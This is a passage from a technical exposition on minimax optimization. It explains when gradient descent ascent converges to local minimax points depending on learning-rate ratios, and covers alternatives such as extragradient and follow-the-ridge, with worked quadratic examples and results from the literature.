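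The main change is in the equation for the min-player. If the max-player's constraints are $s_j(x,y)\le0$, a move in $x$ also shifts them, and the equation becomes

$$\nabla_xf+\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla r_i-\sum_j\beta_j\nabla_xs_j=0.$$

The min-player's slope can now be nonzero even when the min-player has no constraints of its own. Take the score $-x+y$ with $y\le x+x^2$. At the origin, the min-player's slope is $-1$, so increasing $x$ looks profitable. But it also raises the limit on $y$, and the max-player always goes to the limit. The value function is

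$$\varphi(x)=-x+(x+x^2)=x^2,$$

which is lowest at $x=0$. The constraint $s=y-x-x^2$ has multiplier $\beta=1$, and since $\nabla_xs=-1$ at the origin, the two terms in the equation cancel.

The second-order condition again uses the Lagrangian, which in this example is $-x+y-(y-x-x^2)=x^2$. For each critical move $u$, Ma and Ye require a reply $w$ that keeps to the shifted constraints and leaves the score unchanged to first order. The Lagrangian must not curve downwards along that pair of moves. Here the only such reply is $w=u$, and the curvature is 2. If the Lagrangian curves strictly upwards for every nonzero critical move, and the max-player's own problem satisfies a strict second-order condition, the point is a calm local minimax point. Under further assumptions, Ma and Ye give a formula for the reply.

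These results require $Y(x)$ to change gradually. Near $y^*$, $Y(x)$ may shift by at most a fixed multiple of the change in $x$, and the max-player must always have a permitted reply close to $y^*$. In a network problem, for example, the results do not apply at a point where a slight change in the operator's plan rules out every attack similar to the current one.

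## Choosing the learning rates for gradient descent ascent

Whether GDA can settle at a strict local minimax point depends partly on two numbers that the developer sets, the max-player's step size $\eta$ and the learning-rate ratio $\gamma$. For any such point, GDA converges from nearby starts if $\gamma$ is large enough and $\eta$ is small enough. But no single ratio is large enough for every function, and a ratio far larger than necessary makes the min-player learn very slowly.

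### Which resting points attract a run

GDA rests exactly at the stationary points, because both gradients are zero there and neither player moves. To see what happens to a run that starts slightly off such a point, let $u$ be its distance from the point in $x$ and $w$ its distance in $y$. To first order the two gradients are $Au+Cw$ and $C^{\top}u+Bw$, so one step of GDA gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}u_{t+1}\\ w_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}\approx(I+\eta J_\gamma)\begin{pmatrix}u_t\\ w_t\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_\gamma=\begin{pmatrix}-A/\gamma&-C/\gamma\\ C^{\top}&B\end{pmatrix}.$$

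The matrix $J_\gamma$ is the Jacobian of GDA. Its off-diagonal blocks have opposite signs because one player minimises the score and the other maximises it. The matrix is therefore not symmetric, so its eigenvalues can be complex and runs can spiral.

Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $J_\gamma$ multiplies one component of the distance by $1+\eta\lambda$ at every step. The run returns to the point if $|1+\eta\lambda|<1$ for every $\lambda$, in which case Jin and colleagues call the point strictly linearly stable. Since

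$$|1+\eta\lambda|^2=1+2\eta\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)+\eta^2|\lambda|^2,$$

the condition is the same as $\eta<-2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)/|\lambda|^2$. No positive $\eta$ satisfies this unless the real part of $\lambda$ is negative. So $\gamma$ has to give every eigenvalue a negative real part, and then $\eta$ has to be small enough. Jin and colleagues let $\eta$ shrink to zero in their theory, which leaves only the condition on the real parts. Below, "stable" means that this condition holds.

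A point's stability describes only runs that start nearby, but its instability also affects runs that start far away. Jin and colleagues cite a theorem by Daskalakis and Panageas for $\gamma>1$ and $\eta\le1/\ell$, where $\ell$ limits how fast the gradient can change. If some $|1+\eta\lambda|$ exceeds 1 at a point, the set of starts from which GDA converges to that point has zero volume, so a run from a random start will almost never end there.

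### One variable for each player

When $x$ and $y$ are single numbers, $J_\gamma$ has two eigenvalues, whose sum is $-A/\gamma+B$ and whose product is $(C^2-AB)/\gamma$. Both have negative real parts exactly when

$$-\frac{A}{\gamma}+B<0\qquad\text{and}\qquad C^2-AB>0.$$

The ratio $\gamma$ appears only in the left-hand condition. When $B$ is negative, the right-hand condition is equivalent to the Schur complement test, because $C^2-AB=-B\,S$. The left-hand condition then holds for every ratio if $A\ge 0$. If $A$ is also negative, it requires $\gamma>A/B$, so the ratio has to be larger when the min-player's peak is sharper relative to the max-player's.

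The function $-3x^2+5xy-y^2$ has second derivatives $A=-6$ in $x$, $B=-2$ in $y$ and $C=5$ in $x$ and $y$ together. The Schur complement is $-6+25/2=6.5$, so the origin is a strict local minimax point. Gradient descent ascent is stable there only if $\gamma$, the ratio of the max-player's step size to the min-player's, is greater than 3. At $\gamma=1$ the eigenvalues sum to $+4$ and the iterates spiral outwards, because the min-player moves away from $x=0$ faster than the max-player can respond. At $\gamma=4$ the eigenvalues are about $-0.25\pm1.79i$, with $|\lambda|^2=3.25$, so the max-player's step size must also stay below $0.5/3.25\approx0.154$.

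The table gives the largest step size that works for each of several ratios. The last column gives the average number of steps GDA needs to halve a small distance from the origin when $\eta = 0.1$.

| Ratio $\gamma$ | Largest $\eta$ that converges | Steps to halve the distance at $\eta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Moves away |
| 3.5 | 0.077 | Moves away |
| 4 | 0.154 | 79 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 10 |
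| 18 | 2.31 | 8 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1,060 |

A ratio of 3.5 is above the threshold, but a step size of $\eta = 0.1$ is still too large at that ratio. Near the threshold, a run can fail because the ratio is too low or because the step size is too large, and lowering $\eta$ fixes only the second problem. When the ratio is far above the threshold, multiplying it by 10 multiplies the number of steps by about 10.

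The eigenvalues are complex up to a ratio of about 18.5 and real beyond it, so the spiralling stops there. Fiez and Ratliff observe that the eigenvalues at a strict local minimax point generally become real at some finite ratio. They suggest that this may partly explain why GAN developers do well when they combine unequal learning rates with momentum, which reuses part of the previous step.

A low ratio can also make GDA converge to a point that is not a local minimax point. The function $x^2+2xy+y^2/2$ has $A=2$, $B=1$ and $C=2$ at the origin. When $x=0$ the function equals $y^2/2$, so $y=0$ is the max-player's worst reply. At $\gamma=1$ the eigenvalues nevertheless have sum $-1$ and product 2, and GDA converges to the origin for any $\eta$ below 0.5. For general $\gamma$ the sum is $1-2/\gamma$, so a ratio above 2 makes the origin unstable.

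The origin does solve the problem in which the max-player moves first. The min-player's best answer to any $y$ is then $x=-y$, which gives a score of $-y^2/2$, so the max-player chooses $y=0$. With equal learning rates, GDA has solved the max-min problem, which is the drift that Goodfellow warned about. The min-max problem has no solution here, because the max-player can raise the score without limit whatever $x$ is, so moving away from the origin is the correct behaviour.

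When each player has one variable, every stable point with $B\neq0$ is a local solution for one of the two orders of play. If $B<0$, the two conditions make it a strict local minimax point. If $B>0$, the left-hand condition gives $A>0$, and the right-hand one then gives $B-C^2/A<0$, so the point is a local solution when the max-player moves first.

### What a fixed ratio can guarantee

Strict local Nash equilibria, where $A$ is positive definite and $B$ is negative definite, are stable for every ratio. Daskalakis and Panageas proved this for equal learning rates, and Jin and colleagues extended it to any $\gamma$. After a change of scale, the Jacobian is the sum of a negative definite symmetric matrix, with blocks $B$ and $-A/\gamma$, and an antisymmetric matrix that contains only the coupling $C$. An antisymmetric matrix sends every real vector to one perpendicular to it, so adding it to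 a negative definite matrix leaves the real parts of all the eigenvalues negative. If $\eta$ is small enough, even strong coupling can make a nearby run spiral but cannot stop it from converging.

No such guarantee extends to local minimax points. For any fixed ratio, Jin and colleagues construct a function with a strict local minimax point at which GDA is unstable. For $\gamma=100$ it is

$$-x^2+0.2xy-0.005y^2,$$

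where $A=-2$, $B=-0.01$, $C=0.2$ and $S=2$. The origin needs a ratio above $A/B=200$. If the signs of the first and last terms are reversed, the origin becomes the max-player's worst reply, and GDA settles there at every ratio below 200, including 100. So for each ratio the set of stable points neither contains the set of strict local minimax points nor lies inside it.

With more variables, a stable point may be a solution for neither order of play. The origin of the four-variable function from the section on second derivatives is one,

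$$x_1^2+2x_1y_1+\tfrac12y_1^2\;-\;\tfrac12x_2^2+2x_2y_2-y_2^2.$$

The first pair of variables is stable when $\gamma<2$ and the second when $\gamma>\tfrac12$, so GDA with equal learning rates converges to the origin. This result can't be explained by GDA confusing the two orders of play. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* extends the negative finding to other gradient methods, showing that if the two players use the same step size and other settings, there are local minimax points to which the method never converges.

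Changing the units of the variables changes the ratio of learning rates required, but not which points are solutions. For $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ the threshold is $A/B=1$. If $y$ is measured in units a tenth the size, the function becomes $-x^2+xy/2-y^2/100$ and the threshold rises to 100. A ratio that worked for one network architecture may therefore fail for another that represents the same functions with differently scaled weights.

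### Very large ratios

Jin and colleagues prove that every strict local minimax point is stable for all sufficiently large ratios $\gamma$. Conversely, any point that stays stable at arbitrarily large ratios is either a strict local minimax point or has a singular $B$.

When $y$'s learning rate is much larger than $x$'s, $y$ gets close to its best nearby reply before $x$ has moved much. Gradient descent on $x$ then in effect minimises the objective's value at that reply, and $x$ can settle only at a local minimum of that value.

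The eigenvalues show the same separation. If $B$ is invertible and $\gamma$ is large, the eigenvalues of $J_\gamma$ fall into two groups. One group, with as many members as the max-player has variables, approaches the eigenvalues of $B$. The other, with as many members as the min-player has variables, is approximately

$$-\frac{\mu_1}{\gamma},\ -\frac{\mu_2}{\gamma},\ \dots$$

where $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ are the eigenvalues of $S$. All the real parts are negative when $B$ is negative definite and $S$ is positive definite, which are the last two checks of the second-derivative test. In the example with $B=-2$ and $S=6.5$, the eigenvalues at $\gamma=1{,}000$ are about $-1.987$ and $-0.00654$, against predictions of $-2$ and $-0.0065$. The small eigenvalue is also why large ratios are slow, since it sets the speed at which $x$ approaches the solution.

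The exception for singular $B$ matters, because GDA can go wrong at such points in both directions, whatever the ratio:

- The origin of $-x^2+2xy$ is a calm local minimax point, but with $A=-2$ and $B=0$ the eigenvalues sum to $2/\gamma$. This is positive for every ratio, so GDA always moves away.
- The origin of $x^2/2+xy+p(y)$, Hu and Simchi-Levi's example, is not a local minimax point, but with $A=C=1$ and $B=0$ the eigenvalues sum to $-1/\gamma$ and multiply to $1/\gamma$. The origin is stable for every ratio, and GDA settles there if it starts close enough.

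On $xy$ the eigenvalues sum to zero at every ratio, so changing $\gamma$ does not help there either.

Jin and colleagues suggest reading the limit as a training schedule in which $\gamma$ rises very slowly to infinity. This also drives the min-player's learning rate towards zero.

### A finite threshold for each point

Fiez and Ratliff show that the ratio $\gamma$ does not have to go to infinity. A stationary point where $B$ and $S$ are invertible is a strict local minimax point if and only if GDA is stable there for every $\gamma$ above some finite threshold $\gamma^*$. They also prove that if a point is stable at $\gamma=1$ but is not a strict local minimax point, then GDA is unstable there for every $\gamma$ above some finite $\gamma_0$.

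Fiez and Ratliff's result is compatible with the counterexamples of Jin and colleagues because Fiez and Ratliff choose the learning-rate ratio after fixing the function, whereas Jin and colleagues fix the ratio first and then choose a function for which it fails. If a function has finitely many strict local minimax points, the largest of their thresholds works for all of them.

They illustrate the effect with a larger function that contains a rescaled copy of the four-variable function's bad point and two strict local Nash equilibria. At $\gamma=1$ all three points are stable, so whether a run ends at a solution depends on where it starts. When $\gamma$ is above 2, only the two equilibria are stable.

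To compute $\gamma^*$, Fiez and Ratliff look for the ratios at which stability can change. The eigenvalues of $J_\gamma$ vary continuously with $\gamma$, so a point can gain or lose stability only when an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis. That eigenvalue cannot be zero, because the determinant of $J_\gamma$ is nonzero whenever $B$ and $S$ are invertible. It must therefore belong to a conjugate pair, $i\omega$ and $-i\omega$, whose sum is zero.

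So they use $J_\gamma$ to build a larger matrix whose eigenvalues are all the sums $\lambda_i+\lambda_j$. Its determinant is zero whenever two eigenvalues of $J_\gamma$ sum to zero. Such a function, which vanishes at the boundary of the stable region, is called a guard map. Apart from a power of $\gamma$, the determinant is a polynomial in the ratio, and its largest positive root is $\gamma^*$. If it has no positive root, the point is stable at every ratio. Beyond the largest root no eigenvalue can cross the imaginary axis, so the limit $\gamma\to\infty$ determines which side they are all on.

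With one variable each, the sums are $2\lambda_1$, $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$ and $2\lambda_2$, so the guard map is

$$4\,\lambda_1\lambda_2\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)=\frac{4\,(C^2-AB)}{\gamma}\Big(B-\frac{A}{\gamma}\Big).$$

For $-3x^2+5xy-y^2$ the only root is $\gamma=3$, as before.

This threshold is exact, but the value that Fiez and Ratliff construct for bad points is only an upper bound, so a bad point may become unstable at a lower ratio. Their proof uses auxiliary matrices, and the choice of matrices affects $\gamma_0$. They leave the exact value as an open problem.

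Much of this theory is older than GANs. Control engineers have long used singular perturbation theory to study systems that combine fast and slow variables. Fiez and Ratliff point out that a 1986 book by Kokotovic and colleagues already contains the splitting of the eigenvalues, and with it the result for infinite ratios. Guard maps come from work by Saydy and colleagues in 1990. The physical components of an electrical circuit determine how much the speeds differ, whereas in training the developer can choose the difference.

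### How large the ratio has to be

A developer cannot simply compute $\gamma^*$ before training, because it depends on $A$, $B$ and $C$ at the solution, which is not yet known. The calculation is also too large for neural networks. Fiez and Ratliff reduce it to finding the largest positive eigenvalue of a matrix with one row for each pair of a min-player variable and a max-player variable, so two networks with a million weights each give a matrix with $10^{12}$ rows.

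*On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (Li, Farnia and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler estimate that uses only two numbers. Let $L$ be an upper limit on the sizes of $A$, $B$ and $C$, and let $\mu$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $-B$, which is the curvature of the max-player's peak in its flattest direction. The condition number is $\kappa=L/\mu$. If $\gamma>\kappa$ and $\eta$ is small enough, GDA converges to the strict local minimax point when it starts nearby.

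At or below $\kappa$ there is no general guarantee. The function that shows this is

$$-\frac L2x^2+Lxy-\frac\mu2y^2,$$

whose threshold $A/B$ is exactly $L/\mu$. Individual problems may need less. For $-3x^2+5xy-y^2$, both $\kappa$ and the true threshold are 3, but for $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, $\kappa$ is 2.5 and the true threshold is 1. A strict local Nash equilibrium needs no minimum ratio at all, however large its $\kappa$.

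A ratio larger than necessary slows GDA down. Let $\kappa_x=L/\mu_x$, where $\mu_x$ is the smaller of $L$ and the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. Li and colleagues show that when the ratio $\gamma$ is at least $2\kappa$ and the max-player's step size is fixed at $1/(4L)$, the number of steps is proportional to $\gamma\kappa_x$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the ratio therefore roughly doubles the number of steps. They also give a function on which GDA is about that slow.

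They tested this on random quadratics with four variables per player, $L=100$ and $\mu=1$, so $\kappa=100$. Convergence slowed as the ratio rose from 200. At a ratio of 20,000, $x$ hardly moved for about the first 1,000 steps while $y$ climbed, and the score rose before it fell. A ratio far below 200 gave the fastest convergence on one quadratic but caused divergence on another. A low ratio can therefore be reasonable to try, provided the developer checks for divergence.

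GAN developers often use similar learning rates for both players, and Li and colleagues tried to explain why this can work when earlier theory recommended a ratio of order $\kappa^2$. Their result is only a partial explanation. An overparameterised discriminator has $\mu=0$, so $\kappa$ is infinite and the theorem gives no ratio. If equal rates work on such a network, there must be another reason, such as positive curvature $A$ for the generator.

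The theory suggests a low-compute test of a finished run, which is to restart from the point where training stopped, with a higher ratio $\gamma$ and the same $\eta$. With one variable each, a point that was stable at the old ratio and is unstable at the new one cannot be a strict local minimax point, because a strict local minimax point stays stable once $\gamma$ exceeds its threshold. With many variables, the theorems don't rule out a strict local minimax point losing stability and regaining it at a still higher ratio, so moving away from the point is only a warning sign. Staying there is also only weak evidence that the point is a strict local minimax point, since a bad point may become unstable only at a larger ratio than the one tried, or may have a singular $B$.

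All of these guarantees hold only near the solution. Fiez and Ratliff estimate the size of the region from which GDA converges but note that it could be arbitrarily small. A suitable ratio of learning rates also does not rule out cycles elsewhere. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents convergence from nearby starting points, given a suitable step size and ratio, as the best one can hope for in general.

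### Noisy gradients

Networks train on small batches of data, so the gradients are noisy, and with a constant step size the parameters keep fluctuating around the solution. Fiez and Ratliff therefore shrink the step sizes over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. If the ratio of the two players' step sizes stays fixed above $\gamma^*$, GDA converges locally to the strict local minimax point with probability one. Their theorem as printed allows any positive ratio, but the proof uses one above $\gamma^*$.

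Earlier results of this kind required the min-player's step to shrink faster than the max-player's, so that the ratio of the max-player's step to the min-player's grew without limit. According to Fiez and Ratliff, such schedules do badly in practice because the max-player reaches its best reply too quickly and progress stalls. In a GAN, the discriminator may then give the generator almost no gradient to learn from.

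A large ratio also slows convergence more when the gradients are noisy. Li and colleagues show that a number of gradient evaluations growing like $\gamma^3\kappa_x^3/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms, is enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the solution with high probability. For quadratic scores their bound is $\gamma^2\kappa_x^2/\varepsilon^2$, and they do not know whether the cubic bound is the best possible. If it is, a ratio 10 times larger than necessary could require 1,000 times as much data.

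*$O(1/k)$ Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) proves a sharper convergence rate for an easier problem. If the score is strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$, noisy GDA approaches the solution at a rate of $1/k$ after $k$ steps. Such a score has a single saddle point, which is stable at every ratio of the learning rates, so the result does not cover points that are local minimax but not local Nash.

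### Runs that start far away

Guarantees for runs that start far from a solution need assumptions about the whole function. *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* (2025) surveys results on where a run ends up, rather than on the average or best point along the way. The strongest results it cites assume that a saddle point exists and that the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a player's gradient vanishes only at a best reply, holds for both players. These assumptions exclude problems whose only solutions depend on the order of play, such as the sine game.

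If the condition holds only for the max-player, one can still ask for an $x$ where the slope of the value function $\varphi$ is small. In October 2026 Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, settled how well GDA can do this with a fixed ratio and step sizes that never increase. Here $\kappa=\ell/\mu$, where $\ell$ limits how fast the gradient changes and $\mu$ is the constant in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. To bring the slope down to $\varepsilon$ when the gradient noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the number of steps is proportional to

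$$\frac{\kappa^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\kappa^4\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4},$$

if $\ell$ and the starting distance from the minimum of $\varphi$ are held fixed. Upper bounds of this size already existed. Ha proved that no choice of ratio and step sizes does better in the worst case, even if the developer knows $\kappa$, $\sigma$ and the length of the run in advance. The result covers both simultaneous updates and updates in which the max-player sees the min-player's new position.

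The best ratio in this setting is of order $\kappa^2$. With a ratio of smaller order, GDA can fail to find a stationary point of $\varphi$, even with exact gradients. A larger ratio makes the number of steps grow at least in proportion to it. Ha shows the slowdown with a function that has a long, gentle, steady slope, which the min-player has to cross in tiny steps. Taking bigger steps for both players does not solve the problem when gradients are noisy, because the noise in the max-player's larger steps passes through to $x$. On another function, steps that are too big make the max-player unstable and push $x$ away from the minimum.

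With $\kappa=100$, a run already close to a strict local minimax point needs a ratio of about $\kappa=100$, while the guarantee for any start requires one of order $\kappa^2=10{,}000$. Li and colleagues assume that the max-player's peak is strictly curved and that the run is near it, whereas Ha allows flat directions and any start. Li and colleagues left open which ratio is best from a distant start when the score is strongly concave in $y$.

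A developer who needs the guarantee from any starting point may do better by changing the method than by tuning the ratio. Smoothed-AGDA, which holds $x$ near a slowly moving anchor, needs only on the order of $\kappa/\varepsilon^2+\kappa^2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$ steps under comparable conditions, apart from logarithmic factors. The slope of $\varphi$ is also zero at a peak, so a small slope does not establish that the run has found a local minimax point. The developer still has to check the min-player's curvature with the Schur complement test.

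## Methods for points that gradient descent ascent misses

At some local minimax points GDA fails at every learning-rate ratio. The simplest case is the origin of $xy$, where $B=0$. With equal step sizes, one step of GDA takes $(x,y)$ to $(x-\eta y,\ y+\eta x)$, and the squared distance from the origin becomes

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The run therefore spirals outwards however small $\eta$ is, though a smaller step makes the spiral slower. At $\eta=0.1$ the distance from the origin doubles about every 139 steps. Nonconvexity does not cause this, since $xy$ is linear in each variable. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* gives $xy$ as an example of a convex-concave score on which GDA fails at every constant step size.

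Letting the players update in turn stops the outward drift, but the iterates still do not converge to the solution. If the max-player updates using the min-player's new position, the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays constant, so the iterates circle the solution forever.

### Cycles that contain no stationary point

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, showed that runs can also end up on a cycle with no stationary point on it. They studied methods whose step sizes shrink to zero and whose gradients may be noisy. GDA, extragradient and optimistic gradient descent all belong to this family, as do their alternating versions, their averaged versions and versions with several max-player steps per min-player step. In the long run, all of them follow the same continuous motion,

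$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\nabla_xf,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\nabla_yf,$$

because the corrections that distinguish one method from another shrink along with the steps. If this motion has an attracting cycle, a run that comes near the cycle stays with it with high probability, whichever method the developer chose.

The function $-\tfrac14y^4+\tfrac12y^2-xy$ from the section on second derivatives has such a cycle. Its motion is $dx/dt=y$ and $dy/dt=y-y^3-x$, which is a form of the van der Pol equation, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation. Every start except the origin leads to the same loop. The max-player stays near its peak at $y\approx1$ while the min-player slowly raises $x$. At $x\approx0.385$ that peak disappears, the max-player drops to the other peak, at negative $y$, and the min-player starts to lower $x$. A larger learning-rate ratio makes these jumps sharper but does not remove the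 loop. The best choice for the min-player is $x=0$, which the run passes twice in every loop without stopping. The function has no local minimax points, so no method could find one here.

Hsieh and colleagues built other examples by adding small terms to nearly bilinear scores. In one kind, a stationary point repels nearby runs, but an attracting set close by captures them, so a method can avoid a bad point and still stay near it. In another, an unstable cycle surrounds a stable solution, and noise in the gradients tends to keep runs outside the cycle. Extragradient converges on $xy$ itself, so success on a purely bilinear test is little evidence of success on nearby problems.

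How strongly the players interact affects whether the proximal point method cycles. In *The Landscape of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, Grimmer and Lu (2023) found that the method converges from any starting point when the interaction is strong enough, and from starting points near a solution when it is fairly weak. Between the two, cycles can prevent convergence. The method computes each step from the gradient at the point where the step will land, so each step requires solving an equation. Extragradient approximates this step with two ordinary gradients.

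### Extragradient with unequal step sizes

Extragradient, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to move from the original point:

$$\hat x=x_t-\frac{\eta}{\gamma}\nabla_xf(x_t,y_t),\qquad \hat y=y_t+\eta\,\nabla_yf(x_t,y_t),$$
$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\frac{\eta}{\gamma}\nabla_xf(\hat x,\hat y),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,\nabla_yf(\hat x,\hat y).$$

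On $xy$ with $\gamma=1$, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is below 1 for $0<\eta<1$. At $\eta=0.1$, the distance halves about every 139 steps, and GDA takes about the same number of steps to double it.

Near a stationary point, each GDA step multiplies each eigenvector component of the displacement from that point by $1+\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the GDA Jacobian. Extragradient multiplies it by $1+\eta\lambda+\eta^2\lambda^2$. If $\lambda=i\omega$ is purely imaginary, the extra term is $-\eta^2\omega^2$, which pulls the iterates towards the stationary point.

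This matters because singular $B$ produces eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis. Chae and colleagues showed that for large $\gamma$ these eigenvalues are approximately

$$\pm\, i\,\frac{\sigma_j}{\sqrt\gamma},$$

where the numbers $\sigma_j$ measure how strongly the min-player is coupled to the max-player's flat directions. The remaining nonzero eigenvalues follow $B$ and the restricted Schur complement $S_{\text{res}}$, and they have the right signs at a calm local minimax point. So whether a run converges depends on the small real parts of the near-imaginary pairs.

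GDA needs the real parts of the eigenvalues to be negative. Extragradient can still converge when a real part is slightly positive, provided the step size $\eta$ is large enough. For an eigenvalue $a+ib$ with small positive $a$, the condition is approximately $\eta>2a/b^2$. But $\eta$ also has to stay below $1/L$, where $L$ bounds the size of the second derivatives, and sometimes no step size meets both conditions.

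The function $-x^2+2xy$ is such a case. For large $\gamma$ its eigenvalues have real part $1/\gamma$ and squared imaginary part of about $4/\gamma$, so extragradient needs $\eta$ above $\tfrac12$ to converge. Since $L\approx3.24$, the upper limit on $\eta$ is about 0.31, and within that limit extragradient moves away from the solution at every ratio. Extragradient does converge on this function with a step of 0.6 and a ratio of 100, but steps that long can make it unstable in the strongly curved directions of other functions.

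Chae and colleagues prove two local results under mild conditions. When $H$ is invertible and the drift is small enough, runs that start near a stationary point meeting the refined necessary condition converge to it for step sizes $\eta$ just below $1/L$ and all large enough ratios. If the condition fails strictly, because $B$ has a positive eigenvalue or $S_{\text{res}}$ has a negative one, almost no run converges to the point when $\eta$ is below about $0.62/L$ and the ratio is large enough.

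The unequal step sizes are essential because, with equal step sizes, extragradient does not favour either order of play. On $3x^2+4xy+y^2$, for example, it converges to the origin, which is the max-player's worst reply. *HessianFR* (2022) judged extragradient unsuitable for problems with an order of play for similar reasons. A larger step-size ratio corrects this but slows convergence. On $xy$ with $\eta=0.1$, raising the ratio from 1 to 100 increases the halving time from 139 steps to about 13,900.

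Shrinking the step sizes to zero doesn't remove the need to tune them, because the inward pull shrinks faster than the drift. According to *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, extragradient can diverge when all its steps are small enough and converge when they are larger. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020) found in *Explore aggressively, update conservatively* that ordinary extragradient with noisy gradients can fail even on bilinear scores. They proposed making the trial step longer than the actual one.

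For convergence from distant starts, Chae and colleagues assume the Minty condition. It requires a solution $(x^*,y^*)$ such that

$$(x-x^*)^{\top}\nabla_xf(x,y)-(y-y^*)^{\top}\nabla_yf(x,y)\ \ge\ 0$$

for every $x$ and $y$, which means that a small GDA step never heads away from the solution to first order. For $xy$ the left side is exactly 0. For $-x^2+2xy$ it is $-2x^2$, so the condition fails at one of the simplest solutions that depend on the order of play.

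*Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (Lee et al., 2024) proposes Alex-GDA, a version of GDA that converges on bilinear scores. It matches extragradient's bound on the number of steps and computes fewer gradients. *Double-Step Alternating Extragradient with Increasing Timescale Separation for Finding Local Minimax Points* (Kim and Kim, 2024) updates the players in turn within an extragradient scheme, which makes the method stable at some solutions with singular $B$ that other two-timescale methods leave. It also lets the timescale ratio grow without limit during training, so the developer does not need to know a threshold that depends on the unknown solution. Its convergence result for distant starts assumes a star-convex-star-concave score, which implies the Minty condition.

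All of these guarantees concern points that meet the refined necessary condition, but at such a point the max-player can still be playing its worst reply. One example is the origin of $x^2/2+xy+p(y)$, from the section on points the test cannot decide, and extragradient converges to it.

### Follow-the-ridge

Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, corrected GDA with second derivatives. When $B$ is negative definite, the max-player's best nearby reply traces a ridge as $x$ changes. If the min-player moves by $u$, the best reply moves by $-B^{-1}C^{\top}u$. GDA moves $x$ without accounting for this and so slips off the ridge. Follow-the-ridge adds the missing movement to the max-player's step:

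$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta_x\nabla_xf,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta_y\nabla_yf+\eta_x\,B^{-1}C^{\top}\nabla_xf.$$

Measuring the max-player's position relative to the ridge, rather than from a fixed origin, makes the linearised update triangular. Its eigenvalues are then those of

$$I+\eta_yB\qquad\text{and}\qquad I-\eta_xS.$$

With small enough step sizes, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the follow-the-ridge update all lie strictly between $-1$ and $1$ exactly when $B$ is negative definite and the Schur complement $S$ is positive definite. So when $B$ is invertible, follow-the-ridge is strictly stable exactly at the strict local minimax points, and it does not need a large learning-rate ratio. When $S$ has a zero eigenvalue, linear analysis is not enough to determine whether the run converges.

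On $-3x^2+4xy-y^2$, GDA converges to the origin only if the step size for $y$ is more than 3 times the step size for $x$. The second derivatives are $A=-6$, $B=-2$ and $C=4$, so $S=A-C^2/B=2$. With both step sizes at 0.1, follow-the-ridge has the eigenvalue 0.8 twice, so the distance to the origin eventually shrinks by about a fifth per step. On $3x^2+4xy+y^2$, where $B=2$, the origin is not a local maximum in $y$. Follow-the-ridge correctly moves away from it, because its eigenvalue in $y$ is $1+2\eta_y$, which is greater than 1.

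Wang and colleagues compared follow-the-ridge with five other methods on these two functions and a more complicated one, and only follow-the-ridge behaved correctly on all three. On the complicated function, the others appeared to cycle around the solution. The eigenvalues of follow-the-ridge are always real, so the method does not spiral near a solution, and ordinary momentum speeds it up. Momentum cuts the number of steps from the order of $\kappa^2$ to the order of $\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest relevant one.

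The price is the term $B^{-1}C^{\top}\nabla_xf$. In a network $B$ is too large to invert, so Wang and colleagues instead solved

$$B^2z=B\,C^{\top}\nabla_xf$$

with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $B$ with vectors. They squared $B$ because $B^2$ never has a negative eigenvalue, as conjugate gradients require. Squaring also makes the system harder to solve accurately when some directions are much flatter than others.

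They tested follow-the-ridge on small GANs. With data from a distribution with three peaks, GDA and extragradient missed some of the peaks, while follow-the-ridge recovered all three and brought the gradients close to zero. It also recovered them when it started from networks that GDA had trained badly. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, the gradients shrank much faster than under GDA, but they did not vanish, and the images did not show a matching improvement. These tests are therefore stronger evidence that follow-the-ridge improves convergence than that it improves samples.

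The update is undefined when $B$ is singular, so Wang and colleagues added a small penalty of 0.0002 on the discriminator's squared weights. Adding such a penalty, $-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}y^2$, to the function $xy$ gives $B=-\epsilon$ and $S=1/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.0002$, $S$ is 5,000, and the min-player's step size has to stay below 0.0004.

A penalty can also turn a false point into a solution. With the same penalty, the max-player's score at $x=0$ in $x^2/2+xy+p(y)$ is about $50y^4-0.0001y^2$ near the origin. This has a local maximum at $y=0$, but the score there is higher only than at other points with $|y|$ below about 0.0014. The origin becomes a strict local minimax point of the altered score, and follow-the-ridge can stop there.

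*HessianFR* later proposed a variant of follow-the-ridge meant to be more efficient, and *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025) proposed using follow-the-ridge to train quantum generative models.

### The 2023 open problem

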